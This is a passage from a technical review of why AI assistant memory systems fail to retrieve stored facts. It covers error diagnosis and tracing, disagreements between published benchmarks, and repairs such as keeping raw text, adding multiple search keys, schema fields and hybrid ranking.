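| Store check | Prompt check | Fact among the other memories | Fact alone | Likely cause |
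|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or incomplete | – | – | – | Storage |
| Present | Absent | Right | Right | The miss caused the wrong answer |
| Present | Absent | Wrong | Right | A miss, but competing memories would have misled the model anyway |
| Present | Absent | Wrong | Wrong | A miss, and the model cannot use the memory as stored |
| Present | Present | Wrong | Right | Competing memories distracted the model |
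| Present | Present | Wrong | Wrong | The answer model, its instructions or the stored wording |

Only the second row shows that better search would have been enough. In the third row, a team could repair the search and see no improvement because the nephew's egg allergy would still be in the prompt.

The test should add the stored memory to the prompt word for word. The easiest mistake is to add the answer instead. "User is allergic to cashews" spares the model the inference it would have to make from "Cashews put me in hospital, so I never touch them." A single run is weak evidence. If the model answers correctly in 2 of 10 runs with the unchanged prompt and in 9 of 10 with the memory added, the memory made the difference, but one run of each could easily have failed to show it.

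Yuan and colleagues also ran every question without any memories, to identify the ones the model can answer from general knowledge. A correct answer to one of those doesn't show whether the search worked.

The tool-call tests by Shen and colleagues showed that a model will get some questions wrong even with exactly the right memories, so some failures are likely to remain after any repair to the search.

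### Tracing the fault automatically

Checking by hand is slow when the fact passed through the system months before the question. Deng and colleagues automated part of the work by adding tracing code to four systems: one that keeps the recent history in the prompt, plain dense retrieval over conversation chunks, Mem0 and EverMemOS. All four used GPT-4.1 mini to write the answers, and the three that use search ran it with Qwen3-Embedding-4B and returned 10 memories.

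The code builds an execution graph with two kinds of node. Variables are pieces of data, such as a message, a stored memory or a prompt. Operations are steps, such as extracting facts or searching. Arrows show which operation read or produced each variable. In the cashew case, arrows lead from the user's remark to the extraction step, then to the stored sentence, the search, the prompt and the reply. An ordinary log lists the same events by time, with months of unrelated entries between the remark and the question. The graphs averaged about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 arrows.

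The target of the search through this graph is the "earliest decisive faulty operation". An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Its output is wrong.
- Every operation upstream of it worked correctly.
- Replacing its output with the correct one would lead to the right answer, if everything downstream then worked perfectly.

If D(G) is the set of qualifying operations in graph G, and t(o) is the time at which operation o ran, the one to blame is

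o* = arg min t(o), over all o in D(G)

which is simply the earliest of them. For the cashew question at k = 3, the extraction step worked, the search returned three memories without the target, and a correct list would have led to the right answer. The search is therefore at fault. Had the extraction step stored only "User doesn't eat cashews", the blame would fall there, even if the search had missed that entry too.

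"Worked perfectly" is an assumption about the rest of the system, which nobody reruns because replaying hundreds of later steps would take too much computation. The label identifies the first step that failed, but it doesn't show that the actual answer model would have answered correctly after a repair, which is what the hand-over check tests.

Deng and colleagues built a benchmark of 160 failures, 40 from each system. Three people labelled each case independently. The majority decided the label, and a discussion settled cases without a majority. Pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of cases, and they might have disagreed more if the labelling software hadn't shown them suggestions from a preliminary algorithm.

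The automatic tracer is a language model that starts from the messages most likely to contain the needed fact, follows the arrows forward and judges each operation it reaches. A cheaper variant searches the text of all the operations instead of following arrows. The table gives the share of cases in which each method, using GPT-5.4, identified the right type of error and the right operation.

| Memory system | Graph tracer: type | Graph tracer: operation | Search variant: type | Search variant: operation |
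|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | 20.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Plain dense retrieval | 72.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 70.0% | 59.2% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 55.0% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| All four | 54.4% | 38.1% | 53.8% | 46.3% |

When GPT-5.4 was given the log in one piece, with the oldest part cut off to make it fit, it identified the type in 51.9% of cases and the operation in 18.8%. The graph therefore helps much more with finding the operation than with naming the type. The figures are highest for plain dense retrieval, but that system has no extraction step. Its errors can only be in retrieval or in the response, so guessing between the two would already be right about half the time. A single diagnosis from such a tool is a lead to follow up. The graph tracer used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per case, and the search variant used 0.3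 million and one minute.

Each version has a weakness that matters for reworded facts. The graph tracer chooses its starting messages by hybrid search, so it can overlook a reworded remark for the same reason that the memory system did. Adding the correct answer to the question helps, because the answer tends to share words with the remark. This put 70.3% of the source messages in the search's top 8, compared with 59.5% for the question alone, but a live system has no correct answer to add. The search variant tends to go straight to the operations near the end, around retrieval and the reply. With GPT-4.1 mini as its model, it sometimes mistook competing memories for the evidence, concluded that the search had worked, and attributed the error to extraction.

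For the three systems that have a search, the graph tracer's accuracy on operations rose from 44.2% to 58.3% when it was given a description of the pipeline and the list of messages that held the fact. Someone investigating a known failure can usually supply both.

A tool that is often wrong about single cases can still be useful when its findings are combined across many. Deng and colleagues used one such tool to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and the score on LoCoMo conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the same procedure rewrote all the prompts without knowing which step was at fault, the score fell to 44.7%.

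### What retrieval errors look like

GPT-5.4 also summarized the tracer's findings for Mem0 and EverMemOS. Deng and colleagues warn that these summaries may contain small mistakes, and they give no counts, so they are best used as a list of things to look for. In Mem0, the retrieval errors were of these kinds:

- The search finds the main event but not the neighbouring fact that completes the answer.
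- General memories about the person or topic outrank the specific one. A question about someone's next step brings back remarks about planning and flexibility.
- The memory that names the thing is missing. The store held the fact that Calvin had bought a Ferrari, but the search returned vaguer memories about vehicles.
- A question that needs a list gets part of it. Asked how many items of clothing to collect or return, the system found a blazer at the dry cleaner's and missed both memories about a pair of boots.
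- An old value outranks its update, such as 27 bird species seen instead of 32.
- A question about which edits to a guide are finished brings back memories of progress, but not the one recording what is still missing.

EverMemOS has more steps between the question and the prompt, and these add errors. Its reranker ranked old plans above the latest booking. When the system classified the results as insufficient and searched again, its second query was sometimes about the wrong thing. It could also stop searching too early, as when it classified an intention to book campsites as proof of a booking.

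Some of these misses are partly due to wording, most obviously the Ferrari one. Others would occur even if the user repeated the stored words, because several memories on the same subject compete for ten places. Asking the question again in the stored wording distinguishes the two causes, which the tracer does not do.

### Why studies disagree about how much misses matter

Published estimates of the share of failures caused by the memory system range from under a tenth to over nine-tenths. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the studies counted.

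The low estimate comes from *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the paper by Deng and colleagues. *MemTrace* tested 13 configurations with repeated questions about 835 facts from the histories of 20 simulated users. It concluded that when systems failed, the evidence had been retrievable about ten times more often than it had been missing.

The ratio comes from replaying 300 questions to test whether a simple retriever using text-embedding-3-small found the session in which the fact had come up. It found the session for 279 questions and missed it for 21. The original answers to 220 of the 279 were wrong, which is about ten times the number of misses.

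Reaching the right session is much easier than getting the right sentence into a prompt. A session can hold a long conversation about restaurants with one remark about cashews in the middle. Long and colleagues also used the same 279 questions for all 13 systems, so the count does not depend on what any system's own search, such as Mem0's, returned. They acknowledge that reaching the session guarantees little about what the answer model sees, and call the ratio a directional finding that depends on the retriever.

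Long and colleagues' own version of the hand-over check doesn't settle whether the wrong answers came from misses. When they gave the evidence directly to GPT-4o mini, it answered 80–84% of the reached-but-unsolved questions correctly, whichever system had failed on them. They take this as support for their view that the systems failed to use reachable evidence, but a retrieval miss would produce the same result, since the model usually answers correctly once it has the fact.

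For the 220 wrong answers, the success rate was 80.9%, which is 178 questions. If all 21 unreached questions also failed, there were 241 failures in total:

| Failures | Number | Share of 241 |
|---|---|---|
| Session not reached | 21 | 9% |
| Session reached, right once the evidence was supplied | 178 | 74% |
| Session reached, still wrong with the evidence | 42 | 17% |

The 178 failures in the middle could be misses, or the fact could have been in the prompt but lost among other text. Facts missing from the prompt could explain anywhere from 9% to 83% of the failures, and only the saved prompts could narrow that range.

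Long and colleagues do have firmer evidence of unused memories for questions that contain a false statement about the user. In a check of 40 such questions, Mem0's top three results included a highly relevant fact for 32. Yet across all 20 users, GPT-4o mini corrected the false statement only 14.6% of the time with Mem0's memories. When Gemini 3 Flash replaced it as the answer model, the rate was 59.8%. Most of the difference must come from the answer model.

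The high estimate is from Xie and colleagues, who tested five memory systems on 15 months of simulated activity in everyday apps, such as shopping and fitness, for each of ten users. The embedder was text-embedding-3-large and the answer model GPT-5 mini. They sampled 300 failures for each system on each of two tasks, and GPT-5.4 sorted them by what the memory system had delivered:

- evidence with nothing on the subject
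- evidence on the subject that lacks the main fact
- evidence with the main fact but not a detail
- evidence with the right fact and a rival to it
- complete and unambiguous evidence

Only the last group, 2–7% of failures, counted against the answer model. Xie and colleagues therefore put more than 93% down to memory.

Three choices push that figure up. The judge saw only the memories that the model had cited, so a fact that the memory system delivered but the model ignored was counted as undelivered. The sample left out failures with no citation. Any score below 1.0 counted as a failure, including the 0.9 given to a reply that put the start of a weekend walk at 06:35 instead of 06:30. Missing details made up 28–36% of failures when the systems had to fill in the user's profile.

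The remaining figure is still not a rate of retrieval misses, because "memory" here also covers storage. One of the five systems, MemoryOS, compresses its records into layers of summaries, which can lose details.

*DynamicMem* also reports a drop in scores whose cause only the prompt check could settle. The systems scored 52–57% when they had to describe a user's habits, but only 5–10% on the same habits when they had to issue a reminder in a situation such as Sunday morning with the coffee just poured. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to the answer model, which has to work out which routine the situation calls for. But the memory system searched with a description of the situation, and Sunday coffee has little in common with a habit such as a weekly budget review, so the habit may never have reached the model.

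Yuan and colleagues come closer to counting what reached the prompt. They tested all nine combinations of three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them on 1,540 LoCoMo questions, with k = 5, text-embedding-3-small as the embedder and GPT-5 mini as the answer model. The hybrid search method took the ten best results from each of the other two and had GPT-5.2 choose five. A use failure is a wrong answer given when at least one relevant memory was in the prompt. The figures are shares of all questions.

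| Storage | Search | Right answers | Retrieval failures | Use failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Dense | 77.9% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
| Raw chunks | BM25 | 59.2% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Raw chunks | Hybrid | 81.1% | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| Extracted facts | Dense | 72.2% | 21.2% | 5.9% |
| Extracted facts | BM25 | 49.4% | 46.3% | 3.9% |
| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 77.3% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Session summaries | Dense | 70.1% | 20.4% | 8.1% |
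| Session summaries | BM25 | 62.7% | 29.8% | 6.4% |
| Session summaries | Hybrid | 73.3% | 18.2% | 7.1% |

The few remaining errors are replies that contradicted the retrieved memories. Retrieval failures account for 61–91% of the errors, depending on the combination. These failures include facts lost at storage, so the figures for extracted facts and summaries overstate the misses. Raw chunks lose nothing at storage, so their rows are the cleanest measure of the search. The generous relevance judge described earlier has the opposite effect, because it counts some misses as use failures.

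Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *MemSyco-Bench*. With Qwen3-8B as the answer model, 61–62% of the errors made with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the search had found the relevant memory. Their benchmark tests whether remembered opinions lead a model to a wrong answer, such as when a user who associates Australia with Sydney asks for its capital. Most of the difficulty in such questions comes after retrieval, and Xiang and colleagues kept the conversations to about ten turns so that length would not make the search harder.

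They also ran the same kind of count on four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo, and the balance reversed. Between 47.4% and 66.1% of all questions had a wrong answer and insufficient evidence in the prompt, while 5.8% to 13.7% had a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence. On each benchmark, the prompt lacked sufficient evidence in at least three-quarters of the errors. The choice of questions can therefore reverse the conclusion even when the counting method stays the same.

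The answer model can also change the share of errors that come from retrieval. One task in *MemSyco-Bench* requires the model to follow a preference that the user has since updated. A-Mem's search returned both the old and the new version for 98.6% of these questions, and Qwen3-8B got 24.0% of them right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering from the same store, got 73.4%. An error analysis done with a weak answer model will overstate the share of errors that arise after retrieval for anyone who uses a stronger model.

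The table shows how the five rules would classify three versions of the cashew failure. In all three, the restaurant conversation is easy to find, and the model cites the hay-fever memory in its reply.

| Rule | Fact lost at storage | Fact stored, not in the prompt | Fact in the prompt, overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Extraction error | Retrieval error | Response error |
| Yuan and colleagues | Retrieval failure | Retrieval failure | Use failure |
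| Xiang and colleagues | Retrieval failure | Retrieval failure | Failure after retrieval |
| Long and colleagues | Evidence not used | Evidence not used | Evidence not used |
| Xie and colleagues | Memory failure | Memory failure | Memory failure |

Only the rule from Deng and colleagues separates all three, and it depends on labels that people find hard to agree on. The rules at the bottom of the table have such extreme figures because they give the same verdict for every version.

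### The figure to compute

For someone deciding whether to work on the search, the useful number is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer because of a miss:

repairable misses = wrong answers where the fact was in the store, was not in the prompt, and adding it to the same prompt gives the right answer / all questions

Suppose a team asks 1,000 test questions, replaces the faulty ones, and finds 150 wrong answers. The store check shows that 30 of the needed facts were lost or damaged at storage. The prompt check shows that another 75 were in the store but not in the prompt, and the remaining 45 were in the prompt. Adding the missing fact to the prompt corrects 60 of the 75 misses. Repairable misses therefore affect 6% of the questions, and a perfect search would raise accuracy from 85% to about 91%. The 15 other misses would stay wrong until the team also dealt with the competing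 memories or the answer model.

Each type of failure should be measured as a share of all questions, because its share of errors changes whenever the number of other errors does. When Yuan and colleagues replaced BM25 with the hybrid method on raw chunks, use failures rose only from 5.1% to 6.2% of questions, but from 12.5% to 33% of errors, mainly because the better search left fewer errors of other kinds. A team looking only at the share of errors might conclude that its answer model had got much worse.

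The team should also run the prompt check on a sample of the right answers. For some, the target memory will be missing from the prompt, and the model will have guessed correctly or used general knowledge. A slightly different question could then get a wrong answer.

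## Repairs made when a fact is stored

A repair made when a fact is stored has to work before anyone has asked the question. The system runs it on every fact, including the many that nobody will ever ask about. But the user doesn't wait for it, and the original conversation is still available.

### Keep the user's words beside the extracted fact

A model that extracts facts for storage selects them before the question is asked, and any details it leaves out can't be retrieved later. The simplest protection is to store the original text as well.

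*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) measured the effect of this by running two benchmarks through one pipeline and changing only the form of the stored text. The raw version kept the conversation in chunks of 512 characters. In the extracted version, GPT-4o mini wrote out facts, decisions and events. Both versions used bge-m3 for embeddings, a reranker to choose the final 15 entries, and GPT-4o to answer. The second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions about long chat histories.

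| Stored form | Right answers, LoCoMo | Right answers, LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 42.5% | 64.6% |

Raising the number of extracted facts in the prompt from 15 to 60 recovered only 1.2 points on LoCoMo, so their shorter length seems to explain little of the gap between extracted facts and raw text. The gap with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, widened to 20.7 points when a Claude model did both the extracting and the answering. Storing both forms scored slightly lower than storing raw text alone, but that difference could be chance.

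A later comparison, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. In six of seven settings, searching raw conversation with an embedder and a reranker beat every dedicated memory system in the comparison. Replacing the raw text with single extracted facts cut the score on one benchmark from 48.3% to 28.7%. Storing raw text was also faster, taking 0.33 hours for a conversation of nearly a million tokens, compared with 3.25 to 26.95 hours for the other systems that finished.

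A team can keep a memory system that extracts facts and search the original conversation as well. In tests by He and colleagues, the extracted memories and the conversation were searched side by side and the two sets of results reranked together, with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as the embedder and Qwen3.6-27B as the answer model. On LongMemEval-S, this raised SimpleMem from 73.6% to 82.8%, Mem-T from 75.0% to 80.0% and MemoryOS from 73.4% to 76.4%. Only SimpleMem beat two rounds of plain search over the conversation without a memory system, which scored 81.4%. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests preferences, all three systems did slightly better than plain search once they had the source text.

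Storing raw messages does not eliminate retrieval misses. In *Storage Is Not Memory*, Adler and Zehavi (2026) argue that extraction is the wrong basis for memory, and their company's product stores messages word for word. The product normally filters out messages that seem to add little, but they turned the filter off for the benchmark runs. An early version still got 357 LoCoMo questions wrong. When they gave the answer model the whole conversation instead of the search results, it answered 330 of them correctly, so the facts were in the store but the search had failed to return them. Their later version, with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 93.0%, compared with 86.2% for plain dense retrieval over raw text and 61.4% for Mem0. EverMemOS, which does use extraction, had the highest score in that table, 94.5%, so extraction does not always lead to poor results.

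Lewis (2026) makes the case for compression in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, using one developer's history of 14,340 exchanges with a coding agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 shortened each exchange from 371 tokens to 38 on average, and was told to reuse the terms in the exchange and not invent synonyms. Lewis scored 201 searches by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right result always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second.

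| Text searched | Dense retrieval (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, exact) | Best lexical search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.638 | 0.745 |
| Shortened | 0.705 | Significantly worse than raw |

Shortening therefore seems to help dense retrieval, probably because no other text dilutes the relevant sentence, and it hurts lexical search by removing rare words. The best result, 0.759, came from merging lexical search on the raw text with dense retrieval on the short text. The differences are small, and the language models that graded the results agreed only slightly more often than chance. Lewis kept the raw text and returned it to the user, so the experiment supports shortening the text that is indexed but not deleting the original conversation.

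Keeping raw text makes prompts longer. In An's test, the raw version cost 65% more per question, although the price per right answer was about the same. Raw text also makes a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer, because it more often contains something that looks like an answer. On 446 such questions from LoCoMo, GPT-4o declined 6.5% of the time with raw chunks and 15.0% with extracted facts.

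Finally, raw text keeps every outdated value. Whether that does harm depends on the model that answers. Bao and colleagues gave models all the evidence in date order and asked about facts that had changed because another fact had changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% correctly and GPT-4o mini 1.8%. If a user asks the system to forget something, the system has to delete it from the raw text too.

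### Give one fact several keys

For each memory, a system can embed one text for search (the key) and pass a different text to the answer model. One memory can therefore have several keys, each worded differently.

Search engines did this first. In 2019, Nogueira and colleagues trained a model to predict the questions a document could answer, and added those questions to the document before indexing it. The 2024 LongMemEval paper applied the idea to chat memory by adding extracted facts to the keys of raw conversation, which improved both the search and the answers. Lewis's merged search, which has a raw key and a short key for the same exchange, descends from this idea. So does the table in Li's experiment, where a row for every expected wording gave 96.9%.

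The cashew memory might have these five keys:

- "Cashews put me in hospital, so I never touch them."
- "User has a severe cashew allergy."
- "Do I have any food allergies?"
- "What should a caterer leave out of my meals?"
- "Is trail mix safe for me?"

A language model can write all but the first. *PSD* (2026), a paper on how agents write memories, includes a prompt for such cues that asks for a different angle in each and discourages repeating words from the main key. Past questions can also serve as keys. He et al. saved them with the evidence they had retrieved, so that a similar question would find that evidence directly. On PersonaMem-v2 this added between 0.1 and 3.6 points, much less than restoring the source text did.

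Storing five keys for each of 5,000 facts takes 25,000 vectors. If each vector holds 1,536 four-byte numbers, they take up about 154 megabytes, compared with 31 for one key per fact. Exact search needs 38 million multiplications per question instead of 7.7 million. An ordinary computer can easily handle both the storage and the search. Writing the keys takes more computation, since it needs at least one language-model call per fact.

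The ranking needs a change as well, because five keys of one fact can take five of the ten places in the top 10. To prevent this, the system scores each fact by its best key and then ranks facts instead of keys:

score(fact) = highest cos(q, key) among the fact's keys

If each fact is stored under five keys, the search has to fetch 46 keys to be sure of finding ten different facts, because the keys for nine facts can fill the first 45 places.

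Even after merging, extra keys make the top 10 harder to reach, because competing memories have them too. In the invented store of 5,000 memories from earlier, a memory needed a score of about 0.49 to reach the top 10. If every fact has five keys with independent scores, it needs about 0.54. (The true rise would be smaller, because keys of one fact resemble each other.) A new key that scores 0.60 still clearly helps the cashew memory. But a fact whose extra keys all fail to match the user's wording is less likely to reach the top 10 than before, which is a reason to expand only the facts that need it.

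Generated keys can also be wrong. For example, a key might list a nut allergy when the user only choked on a cashew. If the key is used only to find the memory, and the answer model receives the original sentence, a bad key wastes one place in the prompt. If the key's text goes into the prompt, the model may treat the guess as fact.

### Expand only the facts that are hard to find

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, looked for a way to predict, from a vector alone, that an embedder will have trouble finding a text. Their method, ARGUS, starts from a score for how findable a named thing is. Take a church, St. Martin's, which Wikidata links to Romanesque architecture. The first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on Romanesque architecture acts as the question, and the embedder ranks the church's own first paragraph among 799 unrelated ones. If it lands in the top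 50, that is a hit. Repeating this for everything linked to the church gives the retrieval probability score:

RPS = hits / number of linked things tried

If searches based on 20 linked articles find a church 4 times, its score is 0.2. Random ranking would give about 0.06, and Contriever averaged only about 0.11.

Computing the score this way takes many searches, so the researchers trained a small model, called a probe, for each of eight embedders to predict the score from a vector alone. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.64 to 0.78, and the probes put 66–80% of items in the right band of low, middle or high. A low score therefore depends at least partly on where the embedder places a text, before anyone has asked about it.

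To repair a document, ARGUS picks out its names, predicts a score for each, and flags those below 0.3. It looks up each flagged name in a collection of Wikipedia first paragraphs and takes the two best matches. One method appends each paragraph to a separate copy of the document and indexes the copies, so a document with three flagged names gains six entries. The other has Qwen3-30B write a single copy with a short explanation in brackets after each name. Both methods leave the original in the index.

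The tests covered BRIGHT and two similar collections. Averaged over the eight embedders, the appended paragraphs raised nDCG (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points, and the rewritten copies raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8. Starting scores were low. On BRIGHT, the appended paragraphs raised Qwen3-Embedding's nDCG@10 from 10.8 to 16.6. The tests measured only search and did not include an answer model.

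Explaining every name gave most of the benefit of explaining only the flagged ones. With ReasonIR-8B on three BRIGHT subjects, the average score was 15.7 with no repair, 17.2 when ARGUS explained randomly chosen names, 19.7 when it explained every name, and 21.1 when it explained only the flagged ones. Flagging saved less work than one might hope, because the probes flagged 57% to 95% of the names in BRIGHT, depending on the embedder.

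For personal memory, ARGUS covers only part of the problem. It would probably help with "We took the Kangoo to Brittany and the clutch went", because Wikipedia describes the Kangoo as a Renault van. The cashew sentence contains no name for ARGUS to flag, and Wikipedia has no article on the user's nephew. The natural extension is to score whole memories and have a language model add the missing link, such as "cashews (a tree nut and a common allergen)". Training a probe to do this would require memories with known rewordings, which the test described earlier produces.

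### Put critical facts in named fields

A system can store some facts in a database under fixed names, so it can look them up without relying on similarity. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) describe this design for xmemory, their company's product, in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*. A schema lists the kinds of record the database may hold, the fields of each and the permitted values. When a conversation arrives, the system detects which records it concerns, then which fields, then the values, and checks each result before saving it.

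Their example is a user who tried Postgres for the session store, found it too slow and switched to Redis. The system saves Redis as the active database for that component and Postgres as a rejected one. When asked months later which database the session store uses, the system looks up the field, so no wording of the question can rank Postgres above Redis. The wording still matters when the system matches the question to a field, but choosing among a few dozen field names is much easier than ranking 5,000 sentences.

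Fields also help to establish that a fact is absent, which nearest-neighbour search cannot do. Petrov and colleagues distinguish a value that the user said was unknown, one that the user ruled out and one that never came up. For the food-allergy question, a field could work like this:

| Content of the field | How it came about | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cashews | The user mentioned it | "Yes, cashews." |
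| None | The user said they had no allergies | "You told me you have none." |
| Empty | It never came up, or the extraction missed it | "I have nothing on record. Do you have any?" |

The empty field in the last row could mean that the user never mentioned an allergy, or that the user mentioned one and nobody recorded it. Even so, the caterer's form can no longer receive "none" by default.

In the company's own tests, xmemory had an F1 score of 97.1%, against 80.2–87.2% for other memory products. Its weak point is the extraction step, which got 90.4% of individual records right but only 62.7% of complete outputs. A wrong value in a field looks as authoritative as a right one.

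This design fails when a fact needs a field that nobody anticipated. In An's artificial test, where every planted fact matched one of the extractor's types, the extracted store passed 81.0% of multi-step questions, compared with about 25% for the raw chunks. On ordinary conversation, the raw chunks did better. An traced 58 of the questions that only the raw chunks got right. In 29.3% of them, the fact was in no extracted entry, and in another 39.7% it appeared only in a leftover field of surrounding text.

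*DimMem* (2026) uses more general fields, such as time, place, reason and purpose, which suit almost any event but include none for allergies. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (Lacasse, Hatier and Baker, 2026) has the agent itself query a relational database, which makes it easier to audit how the agent reached a record. For most assistants, a sensible compromise is to use fields for the few facts where a miss is dangerous or expensive, such as allergies, medicines and delivery addresses, and to keep everything else as text.

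### Tell the agent what the store contains

An agent that knows the store has an entry type called "food_reactions" can ask for it by name, whatever words the user chose. *Knowing the Store* (October 2026) tested summaries of the store that list the names of stored attributes, such as "hiking_preference", and count the records in each state, but leave out the values.

The study tested outdated records, not reworded ones. It paired each of 148 questions with three versions of a store, and the reader had to judge from the summary alone whether the store held a record that must not be used, such as a cancelled trip. The score was the chance that a store with such a record received a higher rating than one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

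With short lists, simply comparing the question's vector with the vectors of the names did as well as the strongest language models, scoring 0.92 when an old value had been replaced. Rewording the questions so that they shared no content word with any name lowered the score by only 0.02, while a lookup by words fell to chance. The vector comparison works well here because the names are short and the list contains few that could be confused with the right one.

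But when the list grew to 60 names, the vector lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol fell by only 0.06 to 0.07. A large store may therefore need a strong model to read its list of names.

The summary also improved the search. Ordinary top-5 retrieval returned 54 of 104 outdated records (52%), so that the agent could see they were outdated. Also fetching records by matching attribute name raised this to 85 (82%). When the researchers held the number of retrieved lines constant, however, the extra records displaced some that the answer should have used, and the share of those retrieved fell by four percentage points. The researchers did not score any answers.

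The summary can only be as accurate as the stored data. One system, FR-Bank, marked 5,968 entries as outdated, while the reference list had about 102. On a larger set of questions, the vector lookup's score fell from 0.75 with correct labels to 0.59 with FR-Bank's own labels.

*MGRetrieval* (2026) builds its list automatically by extracting keywords from each memory and recording which memories each keyword leads to. This needs no schema, but the keywords for the cashew sentence would be "cashews" and "hospital". The agent could see that the store has something about cashews, but it would still have to connect that to allergies.

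### Check each new fact as it is stored

A system can find out whether a fact needs any of these repairs by trying to retrieve it straight away:

1. A language model reads the new memory and writes three questions that need it, sharing as few words with it as possible.
2. The system runs its normal search on each question.
3. If any search misses the memory, the system adds keys to it, or moves the fact to a named field.
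4. Three new questions test the repair, because the old ones will succeed if they have themselves become keys.

When a store holds few memories, almost any memory reaches the top 10, so the check should require the similarity that a memory will need once the store has grown. In the invented store, that is about 0.49, the minimum for reaching the top 10 among 5,000 memories, rather than the 0.29 needed among 50. A real system can estimate this minimum by searching a filler store of similar memories, much as ARGUS ranks each text among 799 others.

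Testing a fact with three questions catches the worst cases but misses many milder ones. If the questions are independent, a fact that search finds with half of all wordings passes all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), and a fact that search finds with 90% of wordings passes 73% of the time. The language model may also fail to think of the wording the user will choose. "Can I have some of this trail mix?" is harder to foresee than "Do I have any food allergies?"

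Checking 5,000 facts takes 15,000 searches and at least 5,000 language-model calls, spread over the years it takes to fill the store. If 30% of the facts fail and receive four extra keys each, the store holds 11,000 vectors, compared with 25,000 if every fact received them, and the facts that pass add no extra vectors to compete in search results.

None of the studies in this section tested this check. ARGUS comes closest, and its gains support the general approach of finding weak entries first and expanding those. But it predicted failures from vectors, whereas this check would run real questions, and it dealt with documents rather than stored facts. A team that adopts the check should compare it with giving every fact extra keys, using test questions that neither method has used.

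## Repairs made when the question is asked

Once the user asks a question, the system can search using its actual wording, but it must repeat the work for every question while the user waits. The choice of search method can greatly affect accuracy. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) compares five retrieval methods on one shared store, with the same component writing the answers. Their accuracy on 200 LoCoMo questions ranged from 53.0% to 70.5%.

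The repairs below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Return more memories

Raising k needs no extra model. In the invented store of 5,000 memories, the cashew sentence ranks about 90th, so the system misses it at k = 10 and finds it at k = 100. A hundred one-sentence memories take up about 2,000 tokens, which any current model can read easily, while a hundred raw chunks of 512 characters take up about 13,000.

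Published gains from retrieving more passages (a larger k) are modest. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for plain top-k search over Wikipedia passages, with GPT-4o mini as the answer model. Going from 3 passages to 10 raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.6% on HotpotQA, and from 27.1% to 31.2% on MuSiQue, whose questions chain together two to four facts. *MemStrata* (2026) reports a larger gain on LoCoMo with Qwen 3.8 27B. Accuracy was 72.86% with an evidence limit of 8,192 tokens and 78.25% with a limit of 24,000. The evidence in the second run was almost four times as long on average, and other settings may also have changed.

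The extra text can distract the answer model. *MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini the evidence for each LoCoMo question with different amounts of surrounding conversation. The model answered 89.5% of questions correctly from the short passages that held the evidence, and 81.5% from the full sessions those passages came from. The needed fact was in the prompt both times, so the extra text lowered accuracy by eight points.

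When they put the whole conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell to 15.1%. That figure is a poor guide to how much long prompts reduce accuracy, because *MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.83% for the same answer model with the full LoCoMo conversations. The two figures come from different prompts and graders.

With a small store and a newer model, the whole store can go in the prompt. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 mini correctly answered 82% of 50 LongMemEval questions with the whole history, about 115,000 tokens, in the prompt, and 80% with dense retrieval by text-embedding-3-large. A store of 5,000 one-sentence memories is about that size. Including all of it makes a retrieval miss impossible, but the model must then process about 100,000 tokens for every question. With histories of about 500,000 tokens, accuracy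 with the full history in the prompt was only 53.3%, on 15 questions.

### Merge dense and lexical rankings

Hybrid search has to combine two lists whose scores are on different scales, since cosine similarity never exceeds 1 and BM25 has no upper limit. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(m) = 1 / (c + dense rank of m) + 1 / (c + lexical rank of m)

The constant c is usually 60. A memory that is missing from one list gets nothing for that list.

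For the question "What went wrong with the Kangoo?", the target memory might rank 40th in dense retrieval and 2nd in lexical search, while a competing memory about another breakdown might rank 1st and 50th.

| Memory | Dense rank | Lexical rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We took the Kangoo to Brittany and the clutch went." | 40 | 2 | 1/100 + 1/62 = 0.0261 |
| The competing memory | 1 | 50 | 1/61 + 1/110 = 0.0255 |
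| "User had car trouble on a trip to France." | 40 | – | 1/100 = 0.0100 |

The target wins narrowly because it contains the word "Kangoo". The last row is the same fact after extraction removed the name. It shares no content word with the question, so it keeps only its dense score and loses. Hybrid search therefore helps when the question and the stored fact share a name or rare term, but not when the fact is fully paraphrased.

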